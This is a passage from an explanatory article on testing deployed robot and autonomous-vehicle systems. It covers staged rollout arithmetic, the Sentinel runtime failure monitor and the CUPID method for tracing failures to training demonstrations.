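In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (2017), Nidhi Kalra of RAND (not the Kalra of RLInspect) recommended to the US Congress that self-driving cars be introduced in stages. She argued that nobody had a proven, practical way to establish their safety before widespread use, and that developers needed real driving to improve them. She proposed low-risk pilot projects in restricted settings, with data shared between companies and policymakers. At the time, a manufacturer could sell at most 2,500 vehicles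 a year under a safety-based exemption from federal standards, and policymakers were considering raising the limit to 100,000. Kalra suggested keeping the number small at first and raising it once the vehicles had demonstrated their safety on the road.

If each of the 2,500 cars in the small first phase drives 12,000 miles a year, the fleet covers 30 million miles. At the rates Kalra gives, 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.3 deaths and 23 injuries over that distance. One year would therefore be enough to notice a large difference in injuries, but the fleet would need about nine years without a death to reach RAND's 275 million miles. If the fleet grew to 100,000 cars, human drivers covering the same distance would cause about 13 deaths a year, so by the time there was enough data to compare death rates, any excess deaths would already have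 happened.

The rule of three can also help decide how fast to expand a release. After n episodes without a failure, the upper bound on the average number of failures in the next m is 3m/n. If each stage is ten times as large as the one before, that bound is 30 failures for the next stage even after a clean record, which may be acceptable for late deliveries but not for fires.

### Detecting failures during use

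A monitor can stop a run that is going wrong, even in conditions that no test included, but developers often have few examples of failure to train it on. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents a monitor called Sentinel that needs only successful runs and a description of the task.

Sentinel is designed for policies that plan several actions at once, carry out the first few, and plan again. Consecutive plans overlap, so the monitor can compare what the policy intended for a given moment with what it intends after replanning. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right is probably about to fail. Because these policies choose their actions partly at random, Sentinel compares whole distributions of possible actions and adds up the differences:

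$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} \hat D(\bar\pi_i,\tilde\pi_{i+1})$$

Here $\bar\pi_i$ is the distribution of planned actions for the overlapping steps at decision i, $\tilde\pi_{i+1}$ is the distribution for the same steps one decision later, and $\hat D$ measures how far apart they are. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that only about 5 per cent of successful runs would reach.

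A policy that confidently does the wrong thing would never trigger this alarm. Sentinel therefore also sends a video of the run to a vision-language model, which processes images and text, and asks whether the robot is making progress. The model took 14 seconds on average to respond, so it suits slow failures, such as a robot that has stalled. On simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, the consistency check alone caught 44 per cent of failures, and the two together caught 93 per cent. Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushes a chair under a table, in ten successful and ten failed runs.

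| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

A detector that caught all ten failures in a test could still miss a quarter of failures in the long run. The false alarm is less surprising given that Agia set the threshold for this robot from only ten successful runs, so a new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent requires at least 19 successful runs. The guarantee also covers only runs under the same conditions as those used to set the threshold, and Agia acknowledges that there is no similar guarantee for catching failures.

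Monitors that only detect unfamiliar situations can be much worse. In a simulated box-closing task with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded 41 per cent of the time. Three monitors that measured how much the images differed from earlier ones raised an alarm in every successful run. The best version of the consistency check raised no alarm in 93 per cent of them.

Most alarms are false when failures are rare, as with the physicians who stopped safe advice. With one failure in 1,000 runs and false alarms in 10 per cent of successful ones, about 99 per cent of alarms are false. Sentinel also detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them, so an alarm after ten seconds may come soon enough to save a chair but too late to keep a battery out of a shredder.

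Monitoring can supplement the evidence gathered before deployment by turning some failures into safe stops and recording new episodes under the actual conditions of use. But an engineer who multiplies the policy's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate to estimate the rate of undetected failures has to measure the miss rate on failures that occur in use. An arm that steadily shreds 41-gram batteries would look consistent, and a vision-language model would detect the fault only if it could recognise the batteries and had been told that the arm should bin them. Someone still has to check outcomes independently, for example by inspecting the shredder.

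### Tracing failures to the training data

A monitor can stop a bad run but doesn't identify the cause. For policies that learn by imitating human demonstrations, Agia's CUPID method estimates which demonstrations caused the failures. The evaluator runs the policy and scores each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in these runs, CUPID estimates how much each demonstration made that action more likely, without retraining the policy. It adds up each demonstration's influences within a run, multiplies the total by the run's score, and averages the results over all runs. If a demonstration has a total influence of 2 on each of three failed runs and 1 on a successful one, its score is (1 − 6)/4 = −1.25, so it is a candidate for removal.

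In one test, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls mostly occurred in front of a white background, and the policy learned to rely on the background. In tests with a white background, it often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and that book fell. The original policy succeeded in 44 per cent of 25 runs. After CUPID removed the demonstrations that contributed most to the failures, a retrained policy succeeded in 84 per cent.

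In another task, the robot had to move a bin under a shelf by sliding or lifting it. Most demonstrations used sliding, which stopped working when Agia secretly changed how the weight was distributed in the bin. The original policy failed in all 25 runs, while policies trained on the selected data succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of 25 runs each. These improvements are large even for so few runs. But CUPID selected the data using failures with the altered bin, and Agia tested the new policies with the same alteration. A different change, such as a slippery handle, could make lifting the worse choice.

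The scores are approximations that treat each demonstration separately, and computing them for a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy. They are most useful for finding a likely cause, which an engineer can test by changing the background or the bin. Removing the demonstrations and retraining produces a new policy, so the 300 clean episodes recorded with the old policy no longer count towards the new policy's failure bound.
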